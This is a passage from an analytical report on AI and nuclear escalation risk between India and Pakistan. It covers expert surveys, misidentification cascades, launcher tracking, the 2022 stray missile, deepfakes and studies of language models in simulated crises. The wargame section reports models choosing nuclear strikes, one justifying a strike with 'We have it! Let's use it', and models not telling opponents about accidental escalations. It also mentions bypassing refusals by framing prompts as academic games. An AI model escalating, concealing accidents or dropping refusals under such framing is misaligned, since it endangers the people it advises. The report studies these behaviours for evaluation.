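Clary concludes that both sides calibrated their escalation carefully, though each sometimes surprised the other. He writes that the events of 9–10 May were so confusing that neither side could have been sure "whose turn it was". Quicker strikes would add to that confusion. Both governments chose to stop despite the confusion in May, which suggests political will mattered more than the speed of the weapons.

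### What Pakistani experts fear

A survey by the Center for International Strategic Studies, an Islamabad think tank, offers some evidence of how people in the region see these risks. A year after the conflict, Khan, Mir and Abbas (2026), in *Marka-e-Haq*, surveyed 59 Pakistani experts: 26 in nuclear strategy, 16 in diplomacy and policy, 10 in emerging technologies and 7 in conventional military affairs.

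| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is a major India–Pakistan crisis in the next 12–24 months? | Low 41%, medium 34%, high 25% |
| How do AI, cyber operations, surveillance systems and drones affect deterrence? | Moderately or strongly destabilising: over 83%; stabilising: about 8% |
| By what means? (several answers allowed) | Ambiguity about escalation 64%, less time to decide 59%, better targeting and surveillance 44%, autonomous systems 27%, cyber weaknesses 22% |
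| How does the rise of populism and right-wing politics in India affect the risk? | Increases it: 100% |

Khan and colleagues call the loss of decision time the "primary escalation driver". Their evidence is that 11 of the 35 respondents who named it (31 per cent) expected a high risk of crisis, against 4 of the 24 who did not (17 per cent). If the two answers were unrelated, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in five. Respondents who named ambiguity, the most common answer, expected almost the same risk as those who did not.

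The question behind the 83 per cent figure combined AI with drones, surveillance and cyber operations, so the figure doesn't isolate views on AI. The paper acknowledges that its sample is small and hand-picked, and the survey deliberately covered only Pakistanis. The effect of that choice is clearest in the last row of the table, where every respondent thought Indian populism increased the risk. The paper lists no matching question about Pakistan's own politics, its army or the militants whose attacks set off these crises, which are factors Indian experts would probably have put first.

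Still, the fears of Pakistan's strategists matter even where they are mistaken, because a government that expects to run out of time in a crisis may start preparing its weapons earlier.

### Errors that arrive as advice

Software that supports commanders can describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend what to do, and an error in the description can carry through to the recommendation. Suppose a program misidentifies a Pakistani fuel convoy in a satellite image as missile launchers leaving their garrison. A second program adds the launchers to the commander's map. A third, trained on data in which launchers move before they fire, raises its estimate of the chance of an attack. A language model then writes a morning summary that refers to "multiple indicators", although all of them come from one misread image. Ministers see only the summary, so they won't know if an analyst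 doubted the image.

Automation bias makes people less likely to question such a summary, especially when they are short of time. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that AI can be very good at predictions that follow from physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but may fail when it has to infer intentions. A program that predicts Pakistani nuclear behaviour would have six crises since 1998 to learn from, none of which ended in nuclear use, but it could still attach a high confidence percentage to its prediction.

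Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, used human judgement when he decided not to report what turned out to be a false alarm of a nuclear attack. His case is an imperfect comparison for South Asia. Yusuf and Zeb (2026) studied five India–Pakistan crises in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* and concluded that Cold War logic does not apply to the two countries. A computer error in Petrov's bunker might have led to a launch within minutes, whereas one in an Indian or Pakistani headquarters would more likely lead to a conventional strike or a higher state of readiness, which would alarm the other side.

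People can make this kind of mistake without AI. During the crisis of February 2019, Indian officials told the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack. Pakistan's army chief told the US national security adviser, John Bolton, that India had moved first to deploy its nuclear weapons. As Sood recounts, Pompeo claimed American officials needed a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration but regards the American role as critical. Better information seems to have calmed both sides.

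An error of this kind becomes dangerous when nobody outside the chain checks it. Chernavskikh and Palayer therefore recommend that users compare several sources and that any step towards nuclear use require authorisation by several people. In 2019 Washington provided the outside check, but India and Pakistan can't count on that. On 8 May 2025 Vice President JD Vance called the fighting "fundamentally none of our business", though American officials changed their minds within a day.

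The two armies can also check with each other. According to an Indian journalist close to the government, Pakistan called India on the morning of the 2025 ceasefire about an attack on the port of Karachi that it feared was imminent. Clary is unsure of the details. If the call took place, Pakistan responded to a warning by asking India about it, which no program could have done on its behalf.

### Fear for the launchers

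Pakistan carries many of its nuclear missiles on trucks so that India cannot find and destroy them all. An attempt to destroy them would be a counterforce strike, and AI could help India find the targets. It can search far more satellite and drone images than analysts can, match a radio signal to a vehicle, and flag unusual traffic at a garrison's gates.

Finding a launcher is easier than keeping track of it. Two hours after it was last seen, a truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 80 kilometres, an area of about 20,000 square kilometres on open ground. Even if a drone saw the truck just as India fired a missile from 700 kilometres away, the truck could drive about four kilometres before the missile arrived. India would have to watch the truck almost continuously and correct the missile's course in flight, while Pakistan used tunnels, decoys and jamming.

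The attacker also has to find nearly everything. The next table uses an invented force of 100 launchers.

| Share of launchers found | Share of those destroyed | Launchers left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 60 |
| 90% | 80% | 28 |
| 99% | 95% | 6 |

An Indian planner who expected 28 Pakistani launchers to survive an attack would have strong reason not to launch one, since a single warhead could destroy much of a city. But a Pakistani planner might notice that better tracking had cut the number of surviving launchers from 60 to 28, and wonder how many would be left after the next improvement. Indian missile defences might also stop some of the missiles Pakistan fired back. Pakistan could therefore come to fear a disarming strike long before India was able to carry one out.

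Pakistan's obvious response would be to move launchers out of their garrisons early in a crisis. That would make them harder to hit, but on Indian sensors it would look much like preparation to fire. Pakistan might also give officers in the field advance authority to launch in case they lost contact with headquarters. It would be most tempted to do this with the Nasr, a missile with a range of only 70 kilometres that has to operate near the fighting, where jamming is most likely. Delegation would increase the number of people who could start a nuclear war. Pakistan has long said that the National Command Authority controls all its nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that it delegated any of that control in 2025.

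India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first only partly reassures Pakistan, because it rules out a nuclear counterforce strike but not one with conventional cruise missiles. India showed in May 2025 that it can deliver such missiles across much of Pakistan. It also attacked air-defence radars on 8 and 9 May, and each radar it destroyed left Pakistan a little more exposed to a larger attack. Indian media, cited by the Stimson Center, reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared attacks on its command systems after the strikes of 10 May. The Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning, has offices a little over a kilometre from the Nur Khan air base, which India hit.

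American officials received what CNN called "alarming intelligence" on 9 May, before those strikes. Clary suggests that Washington may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear stockpile, but this is informed guesswork. If Pakistan did raise its readiness, it was probably more concerned about conventional Indian attacks than about Indian software.

Chernavskikh and Palayer expect key parts of the technologically advanced powers' arsenals to survive AI-assisted attacks in the near term, because an attacker would still need enough weapons to destroy dispersed and hardened targets. They think smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Sood describes Pakistan's sea-based deterrent as missiles on surface ships, which are much easier to find than submarines. India has begun to put nuclear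 missiles on submarines but hasn't finished that fleet, so it has similar reasons to worry about Chinese tracking.

The same sensors could reassure India in a crisis. If Indian analysts could see that Pakistan's launchers were still in their garrisons, they would not have to assume the worst, as officials in both countries apparently did in 2019. But Pakistan would know that India could see the launchers, and might be frightened into dispersing them.

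### Drones and missiles that look like something larger

In June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 drones against airfields across Russia. By one estimate, they disabled 10 to 13 bombers that could carry nuclear as well as conventional weapons. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a second SIPRI paper (Wan 2026), points out that Russia had to judge whether Ukraine meant to weaken its nuclear forces and whether Western governments had helped. Some Russian experts and bloggers discussed or demanded a nuclear response, but officials did not call for one.

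India and Pakistan could face the same problem, because both have dual-capable aircraft. Cheap drones that autonomously identify parked aircraft would make it easier to destroy some of them in a conventional raid. The defender would also have to work out who sent the drones. Militants could launch small drones from inside India, and New Delhi would have to decide within hours or days whether the Pakistani state was responsible.

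The drone fighting of May 2025 shows how differently two governments can read the same exchange. India described its drone strikes on the morning of 8 May as a reply to a Pakistani drone attack the night before, of the same type and intensity. But Pakistan had publicly denied that attack, so its people saw only new Indian aggression. Clary adds that even Pakistanis who believed India might not have thought the reply proportionate, because Pakistan had reportedly attacked fairly small cities, while India struck at Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest. Better software would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about fairness and one of them was lying.

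AI could worsen a crisis by misidentifying aircraft. Both sides sent decoys or cheap drones to confuse radars. A program that mistook a decoy for a crewed jet would report a nonexistent air raid, and commanders might respond to it. However, drones are slow, and a crew with an hour or more to watch one approach can check it by radar, camera and telephone. Drones are therefore less likely than missiles to cause a hasty nuclear decision.

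Missiles that exist in both nuclear and conventional versions are harder to judge. In 2019 Pakistan's foreign secretary told Western ambassadors that India had moved a missile unit closer to the border. Sood does not vouch for the claim, but he notes that by then India's shortest-range Prithvi carried only conventional warheads, while later versions remained with its nuclear forces. Image-recognition software might identify a Prithvi launcher correctly, but improving its accuracy would not reveal whether the warhead was nuclear, because the image would not show this.

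Restraint in the choice of weapons helps. Pakistan held back its Babur cruise missile in May 2025 because firing a dual-capable weapon risked sending a nuclear signal, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. It used Fatah missiles with conventional warheads instead. Khan and colleagues write that Pakistan has since set up a separate army rocket force. If Pakistan kept nuclear weapons out of that force entirely, and India believed it, Indian officers would have less reason to fear that an incoming Fatah was nuclear.

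Khan and colleagues also call the BrahMos dual-capable, but outside estimates of India's nuclear forces generally leave it out. In a crisis, Pakistan's belief about whether the missile could carry a nuclear warhead would matter more than whether India had built a nuclear version.

### The stray missile of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 an unarmed BrahMos missile flew from India into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. Nobody was killed. Pakistan's air force said it had tracked the missile from the start, and that the flight lasted just under seven minutes, less than four of them in Pakistani airspace. India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. That August, after an inquiry found that officers had not followed procedures, India's air force dismissed three of them.

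Several things made it easier for Pakistan not to retaliate. The missile came without aircraft or further launches, and it did not explode. The two countries were not in a crisis, and their ceasefire in Kashmir was a year old. Bloomberg reported at the time, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. If that is correct, the episode came closer to an exchange of missiles than either government publicly suggested.

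India said nothing publicly for two days and apparently did not use the military hotline to explain the accident.

Pakistani leaders could hardly have met while the missile was in flight, so they had no time to think carefully until it had landed. It mattered that Pakistan did not have to respond before then. Automation would have been most dangerous if it had removed the chance to wait, for example by assigning a Pakistani missile battery to strike the launch site and prompting an officer to confirm within a minute.

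Automation could also have helped. A Pakistani program might have alerted the duty officer that a single missile with no supporting attack did not fit the pattern of an Indian strike. On the Indian side, an automatic lock could perhaps have stopped the launch, since the inquiry blamed people who departed from procedure. But accidental launches are so rare that the Pakistani program would have almost no examples to train on, so engineers would have to write in the possibility of an accident themselves.

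Timing would affect how both people and software interpret a stray missile. In a quiet month, a lone missile may well be an accident. On the night of 9–10 May 2025, when India was firing BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases, almost anyone would have taken a stray one for part of the attack. If it had fallen on a nuclear site, India's claim that it was an accident would probably have sounded like an excuse. Because India has now used the missile in combat, Pakistan may be less patient with the next accident, whatever software it uses.

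### Fabricated video and reports

Wan makes the strongest claim about AI in the May 2025 conflict, writing that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly including a direct nuclear confrontation. He says mainstream media on both sides broadcast artificially generated content that supported false stories of captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets. General Chauhan, then India's Chief of Defence Staff, said the armed forces spent 15 per cent of their time countering fake news.

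The claim takes up one paragraph of a paper about many kinds of weapons. It rests on an article in The Diplomat and a Times of India report of Chauhan's remarks. Wan does not name any AI-made fakes or show that a false report changed a military decision. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* (2026) gave the warning a wider audience. It also reported that the Indian army chief, General Dwivedi, said nuclear matters never came up in the talks between the two armies' operations chiefs.

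The investigative group Bellingcat traced an AI-altered video in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. About 700,000 people viewed it on X before a warning was added, and Indian news outlets reported it as real. Fact-checkers also identified an AI-generated picture of Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in ruins.

The rumour with the most obvious nuclear implications was that India had struck an alleged nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. It spread on social media and did not depend on AI. At least one of the videos in circulation dated from 2015. The Stimson Center found minimal evidence of a strike, and the Indian Air Force denied making one. Official statements could be just as misleading. In the early hours of 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman said that India had fired six missiles that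 landed on Indian territory, and no evidence supports that claim either. Generative AI makes false pictures easier to produce and more varied, but in 2025 old footage and confident official statements had much of the same effect.

A fake could lead to escalation through public opinion. People who see a false report of an atrocity or a lost city may demand revenge, making it harder for their government to accept a ceasefire. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 47 per cent of experts chose domestic audience pressure as the main way Indian populism leads to escalation. But fakes can also make escalation less likely. Many of the fakes of May 2025 portrayed the audience's own side as winning, and a public that believes it has won may be more willing to stop fighting. Both governments declared victory and accepted the ceasefire. According to Sood, Pakistan avoided pressure to retaliate in 2016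 by denying that Indian soldiers had raided its side of the Line of Control, which let both governments save face.

Misleading a commander is harder than misleading the public. Air force officers know which of their aircraft have landed, and a general who sees a video of a burning air base can telephone the base. A fake is more dangerous when the commander cannot quickly check it, either because it shows something across the border, such as launchers leaving a garrison, or because an attack has cut the telephone line. A fake could also reach the commander through software that collects social media posts as intelligence and uses a language model to summarise them. The commander may then see only a line of text, without the odd lip movements that might have shown the video was false.

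An enemy could also imitate a superior officer's voice and give a false order. Armed forces protect nuclear weapons against this with codes and with rules that require more than one person to act. But conventional units under fire may rely on a familiar voice over the radio, and a forged order could start an exchange that both governments were trying to avoid. Codes that change daily and a rule to call back on a known line would stop most such forgeries at little cost and without AI.

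## What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers study how language models behave in fictional nuclear crises because they can't observe a model advising a government in a real one. The models choose whether to negotiate, threaten or attack, and the researchers measure how far the models escalate. The results look alarming, but they depend heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the prompt.

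### How a simulated crisis works

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this research. In its experiments, a language model played eight fictional nations, loosely based on real ones, over 14 simulated days that each followed the same steps.

1. A program sends each nation a prompt with its goals, its rivals and the events so far.
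2. The model writes up to 250 words of private reasoning for that nation. It then picks up to three actions from a menu of 27, which runs from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack, and can also send messages.
3. A second model describes the consequences, and the program adds this description to the next day's prompts.

Afterwards the researchers scored every action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary diplomacy, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. A nation that offered peace talks, made a show of force and launched a conventional attack on the same day would score 30.

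Rivera and colleagues ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations. No model's escalation score fell significantly over the 14 days in any situation, even the one that began without a conflict. In that situation, GPT-3.5's average score more than doubled, and it made about one nuclear strike per run. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm made about 20 nuclear strikes per run, and justified one of them with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

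The average score can mislead a ministry that uses it to choose a model, because 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. From the peaceful start, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 with no violent acts, while Llama 2 averaged 4.4 but made four nuclear strikes in its ten runs.

### The 21 games of *AI Arms and Influence*

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated two nuclear-armed superpowers instead of eight nations, inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and the other had a larger army. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

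On each turn a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Both sides move at the same time. They choose from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models see verbal descriptions of the options but not these values. Whichever side takes the more escalatory action usually gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game.

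Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95 per cent of the games. The table converts Payne's percentages into the number of times each model reached a given level. Each model appears 14 times, because a game against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Level of nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat to cities (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
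|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2, both through accidents |

Payne also writes that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of games. This is an upper limit, because he counts every action valued at 450 or above, including threats against cities (850 and 950), in which nobody fires a weapon.

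The accidents came from a rule meant to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a model acted at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that action with one up to three steps higher. At a 10 per cent risk per turn, a state that stayed at the nuclear level for ten turns would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

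GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war in two games, both times by accident. It chose a final nuclear warning in one and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both to 1,000, the level for strategic nuclear war. In some footnotes, Payne wrongly writes that GPT-5.2 "chose" that level. Accidents may also have inflated the column for nuclear use, since three steps are enough to turn a forward deployment of nuclear weapons into a strike. They can't explain the nuclear signalling, because the accident rule applied only to states that were already at that level.

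Only the state that had the accident knew it was one. No model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, although the prompts suggested considering this, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Governments aren't reliably better at disclosing accidents. India said nothing publicly for two days after its missile went astray in 2022.

### Deadlines and the rules of the game

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when a game had a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175, a forward deployment of nuclear weapons, to 900, a level between a threat to cities and a final warning. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. In one contest over minerals, it was behind on the last turn and used a nuclear weapon, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude did better without a deadline, winning all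 six open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. Gemini was erratic in both kinds of game, and its actions matched its announced intentions only half the time.

The scenarios may be part of the explanation, along with time pressure. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while the games with deadlines included one in which the player's regime faced destruction and another in which whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

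The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But his rules generally give territory to the side that escalates further, and the victory conditions do not count deaths, so a model that tries to win has good reason to avoid concessions. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions, but the side that took them could still gain territory.

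### One model, very different results

Later experiments show how much the design matters. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, replaced the long game with single questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers gave each scenario to eight models, varying which real country was the decision-maker, and asked every version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the last move of a game in which only the player has nuclear weapons and a launch guarantees victory.

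GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies.

| Experiment | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis, five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | Reached the level of nuclear use in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns, often with national survival at stake | Reached that level in 8 of 8 appearances |
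| Touchent | Final move, no possible retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

It would therefore be wrong to call GPT-5.2 cautious or aggressive without saying what it was asked. The newer studies do not show whether models have become safer or more dangerous since 2024, because they used different games as well as different models. They did find that capable recent models still escalate under some conditions, so escalation is not limited to the weaker models of 2024.

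Small changes to a scenario's wording can also affect some models' answers. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to some scenarios, one about a danger to the state's survival and one about a strategic nuclear strike. The share of answers that involved threatening or using nuclear weapons rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points for GPT and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

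Language had a larger effect in Touchent's game. When the player was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the English prompt but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English, up from 40 per cent without that instruction, and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent did not test Hindi or Urdu. Indian developers train models for many languages, so safety tests conducted only in English could miss how those models behave in other languages.

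In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) treat this sensitivity as good news. They reran part of the 2024 experiment with a small Mistral model and tried to make it escalate less. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, cut the average escalation score by up to 48 per cent. A short instruction to consider ways of de-escalating cut it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

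Elbaum and Panter's evidence supports only the narrower claim that users can make one small model less aggressive in one game. A low temperature makes a model stick to its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is sensible. At a low temperature, several models in Touchent's game would presumably have launched every time. An instruction to de-escalate could also lead a model to play down a real attack, and Elbaum and Panter did not measure how well the nations achieved their other goals. If 50 words can change how aggressive a model is, a frightened officer may write an instruction that makes it escalate.

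### India, Pakistan and human experts

In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models advise states including India and Pakistan. When advising Pakistan, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 19.9 per cent of answers, second only to North Korea at 31.1 per cent. India, Israel and the United States had the three lowest rates, with the United States lowest at about 10 per cent. Nearly all of these choices were threats rather than nuclear use.

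This difference may not be a bias, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use and some models cited the policies of the state they were advising. But the scenarios were otherwise identical. The benchmark did not test whether models make the same association when they predict behaviour. If they do, an Indian officer might get a more frightening forecast about Pakistan than a Pakistani officer would get about India from the same facts.

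An earlier benchmark suggests that such rankings don't transfer well to other tests. According to Elbaum and Panter, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models were most aggressive when they acted for the United States or Britain. It covered foreign policy more broadly, and those two countries use military force more commonly than they make nuclear threats.

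*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) includes a border dispute involving India and Pakistan, but it pairs Pakistan with France, and India seems to be the country they are in dispute over. The scenario does not simulate what India and Pakistan would do to each other.

None of the eight models in the 2026 benchmark was built in India. The results still have some bearing on what Indian agencies might use, because Sarvam sells access in India to open-weight models from the developers of GLM and DeepSeek, though not necessarily the versions tested. In the benchmark, GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often and were the least consistent. Their Chinese origin doesn't explain the result, because ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, chose nuclear options least often.

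Little evidence exists on how models compare with human experts in simulated crises. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues put models and national-security experts through a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, they found the models "significantly more aggressive", but Touchent quotes a milder statement from their paper, that the responses "can be more aggressive". That game had no nuclear options. The two 2026 studies with the most detail on nuclear choices, by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, had no human players, so they can't show that a model is more dangerous than the officer it would advise.

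### What carries over to a headquarters

Jensen and colleagues count India and Pakistan among seven nuclear-armed states that have said, in some form, that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A model that plays a national leader is therefore a poor stand-in for one that summarises reports or drafts options for a general. A summary can still push a general towards escalation, as in the earlier example of the misread fuel convoy, but these experiments did not measure that.

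The models' predictions, which Payne recorded, are closer to military staff work than their launches are. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponent's next move by at least 200 points in 11 per cent of its forecasts, Gemini in 8 per cent and Claude in 6 per cent. Before one defeat, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. An intelligence officer could easily receive a similar report that includes the warning but reaches the wrong conclusion.

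Models have nothing to lose in a nuclear war, and Payne suggests that they may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools because they lack fear. But human players in a wargame don't risk their lives either. Fear matters most when models are compared with real leaders, and a leader advised by a machine would still feel it. The danger is that the leader might mistake fluent advice for the judgement of someone who shares the risk.

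The fictional setting can affect whether a model answers at all. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model in a real headquarters might refuse too, which would make the launch rates irrelevant but could leave the staff without help during a crisis. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that the crisis was simulated, and the models still escalated. Rivera and colleagues also warn that users can easily undo a model's safety training. An army that adapts an open-weight model with its own documents should check that this has not made the model more like the raw GPT-4.

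The models' inconsistency is the finding most likely to apply outside simulations, because it doesn't depend on the model playing a leader. In the benchmark, all five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once wouldn't know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

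### Tests a ministry could run

Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios, so a ministry could run them on Sarvam's models or any others it is considering. They recommend repeating every question, shuffling the order of the options, varying the country and checking whether the options leave out answers the model would otherwise give. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time.

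Five runs of a scenario are enough to show that a model is unstable but not to find rare answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 2 per cent of runs, five runs will miss it about nine times out of ten. It takes about 150 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A ministry could do that many runs only for the few scenarios where a single bad answer would matter most.

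A more useful test for headquarters software would have the model summarise intelligence reports. Officers could write 50 sets of invented reports and vary which of two countries is acting, whether the commander has a deadline, and whether the text is in English, Hindi or Urdu. Running each of the resulting 600 prompts 20 times would produce 12,000 summaries, about 3 per cent of the number of answers Jensen and colleagues collected. Reviewers who don't know which version they are reading would rate how threatening each summary sounds. If the ratings rise when the only change is a deadline, the model is adding alarm that isn't in the reports.

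The sets should come in pairs, one describing a real attack and the other an accident or false alarm with similar early signs. One pair could resemble the stray missile of 2022. In one version the missile would be unarmed and launched alone, and in the other it would be the first of many. Testers should count missed attacks as well as false alarms, because otherwise a model that always advises calm would get a perfect score.

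Experienced officers should answer the same questions without the model. If they disagree widely, the ministry has no grounds for failing a model whose answers match one group's, but it can require the model's output to include the uncertainty. If nearly all of them agree and the model's answer differs, someone should find out why before the model enters service.

The ministry should test the complete system that officers will use, including its instructions and document search, and repeat the tests after every update. It should also set the pass mark before seeing the results, because a ministry that has already announced a system will be tempted to accept any score.

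## What a national AGI programme would change

Neither India nor Pakistan has announced a programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Abhishek Singh, who runs the IndiaAI Mission, said in February 2026 that India was not in the race for AGI, according to Hindustan Times' *Not chasing AGI, betting on scale*. Pakistan's Islamabad AI Declaration does not use the term, although a newspaper used it to describe the declaration. An AGI programme in South Asia is therefore hypothetical. But American and Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI, and their success or failure would affect India and Pakistan.

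### What India says it wants

Singh said India's priority was systems that work for its whole population and run on Indian soil. He wanted people to judge models by the problems they solve, and said they "need not be a trillion parameter model". He also hoped India would become the world's capital for inference (running trained models for users). He thought that this would take 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs, and that even a million would be too few if every Indian used AI. Yet in the same interview he said India could "leap frog" the United States and China.

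The national budget that month matched his more modest statements. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (2026) notes that the finance minister mentioned AI about 11 times, mostly when discussing public services, schools and farming, but announced no large investment in frontier models.

Officials have since sounded more ambitious. In June, S. Krishnan of the electronics ministry said that India "won't be second to anybody" in building models (The Pioneer, *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models*, 2026). He was launching a 14-billion-parameter video generator, which is not a frontier system. In November he told reporters that the state was supporting Sarvam's work towards a trillion-parameter model. Singh had called that size unnecessary nine months earlier.

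This is a real change in ambition, but Krishnan did not present the model as a step towards AGI. The mission's second phase doesn't look like an AGI programme either. Athrady reports in *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding* that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, promised it more money. Krishnan told NDTV that more than 200 companies had shown interest in the next phase, and that the government was working out how to subsidise inference as well as training. Vaishnaw wants India to lead the world in AI applications, though the government is also finalising a plan for an Indian GPU, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

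### How far India is from the frontier

The amount of arithmetic used to train a model is a rough guide to how far a country is from the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Suppose India devoted all 38,000 GPUs in its national pool to one model for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves about 40 per cent of that:

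38,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶

The result is about a quarter of the Grok 4 estimate, so the pool would need a little over a year to match it. At the average lowest bid of ₹115 per GPU-hour, that run would cost about ₹4,000 crore, most of the mission's computing budget. India could therefore afford one such run in theory, but no one else could use the pool's GPUs for a year, and the run would only match the computing used to train a model from 2025.

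Engineers can also estimate a model's training computation by multiplying the number of parameters it uses for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. The factor is six because each parameter takes about two operations to process a token and four more to learn from it. Financial Express reports that EKA-1, with 26 billion parameters, was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took at most 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and probably far fewer, because EKA-1 uses only some of its parameters for each token.

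Sarvam was reportedly granted 4,096 H100s for six months, which limits how much computing it could do on them. The table also gives an illustrative figure for Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, assuming that it was trained on as many tokens as EKA-1 and uses every parameter for each token.

| Training run or computing pool | Operations | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| EKA-1, at most | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.2% |
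| Sarvam 105B, illustrative | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 1% |
| Planned secure government cluster (3,000 GPUs), 90 days | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
| Sarvam's reported grant, all uses | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 5% |
| National pool, 90 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 24% |
| 100,000 GPUs, 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 62% |
| Grok 4 (Epoch's estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

India could not use its whole national pool of GPUs to train one model. Business Standard counts 14 companies that won bids to supply the GPUs, so the chips are spread across many buildings. Chips constantly exchange results during training, and slow links between sites would leave most of them idle. The pool also mixes chips from several manufacturers, and some need different software, which makes them hard to combine in one job. Hundreds of projects also share the pool. The largest cluster that one supplier can provide is a better guide to what India could train.

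The planned trillion-parameter model would not necessarily close the gap, because parameter count is a better guide to how much memory a model needs than to how capable it is. If the model used 30 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, training would take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or half a per cent of the Grok 4 estimate. Sarvam could do that in about three weeks on the 4,096 H100s it was reportedly granted.

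Besides more computing, a national AGI programme would need researchers who have trained large models before and investors who will pay for failures. Developers test many smaller versions before a final training run to learn which methods work, and Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on such experiments. A country that can afford only one large run has to get it right the first time.

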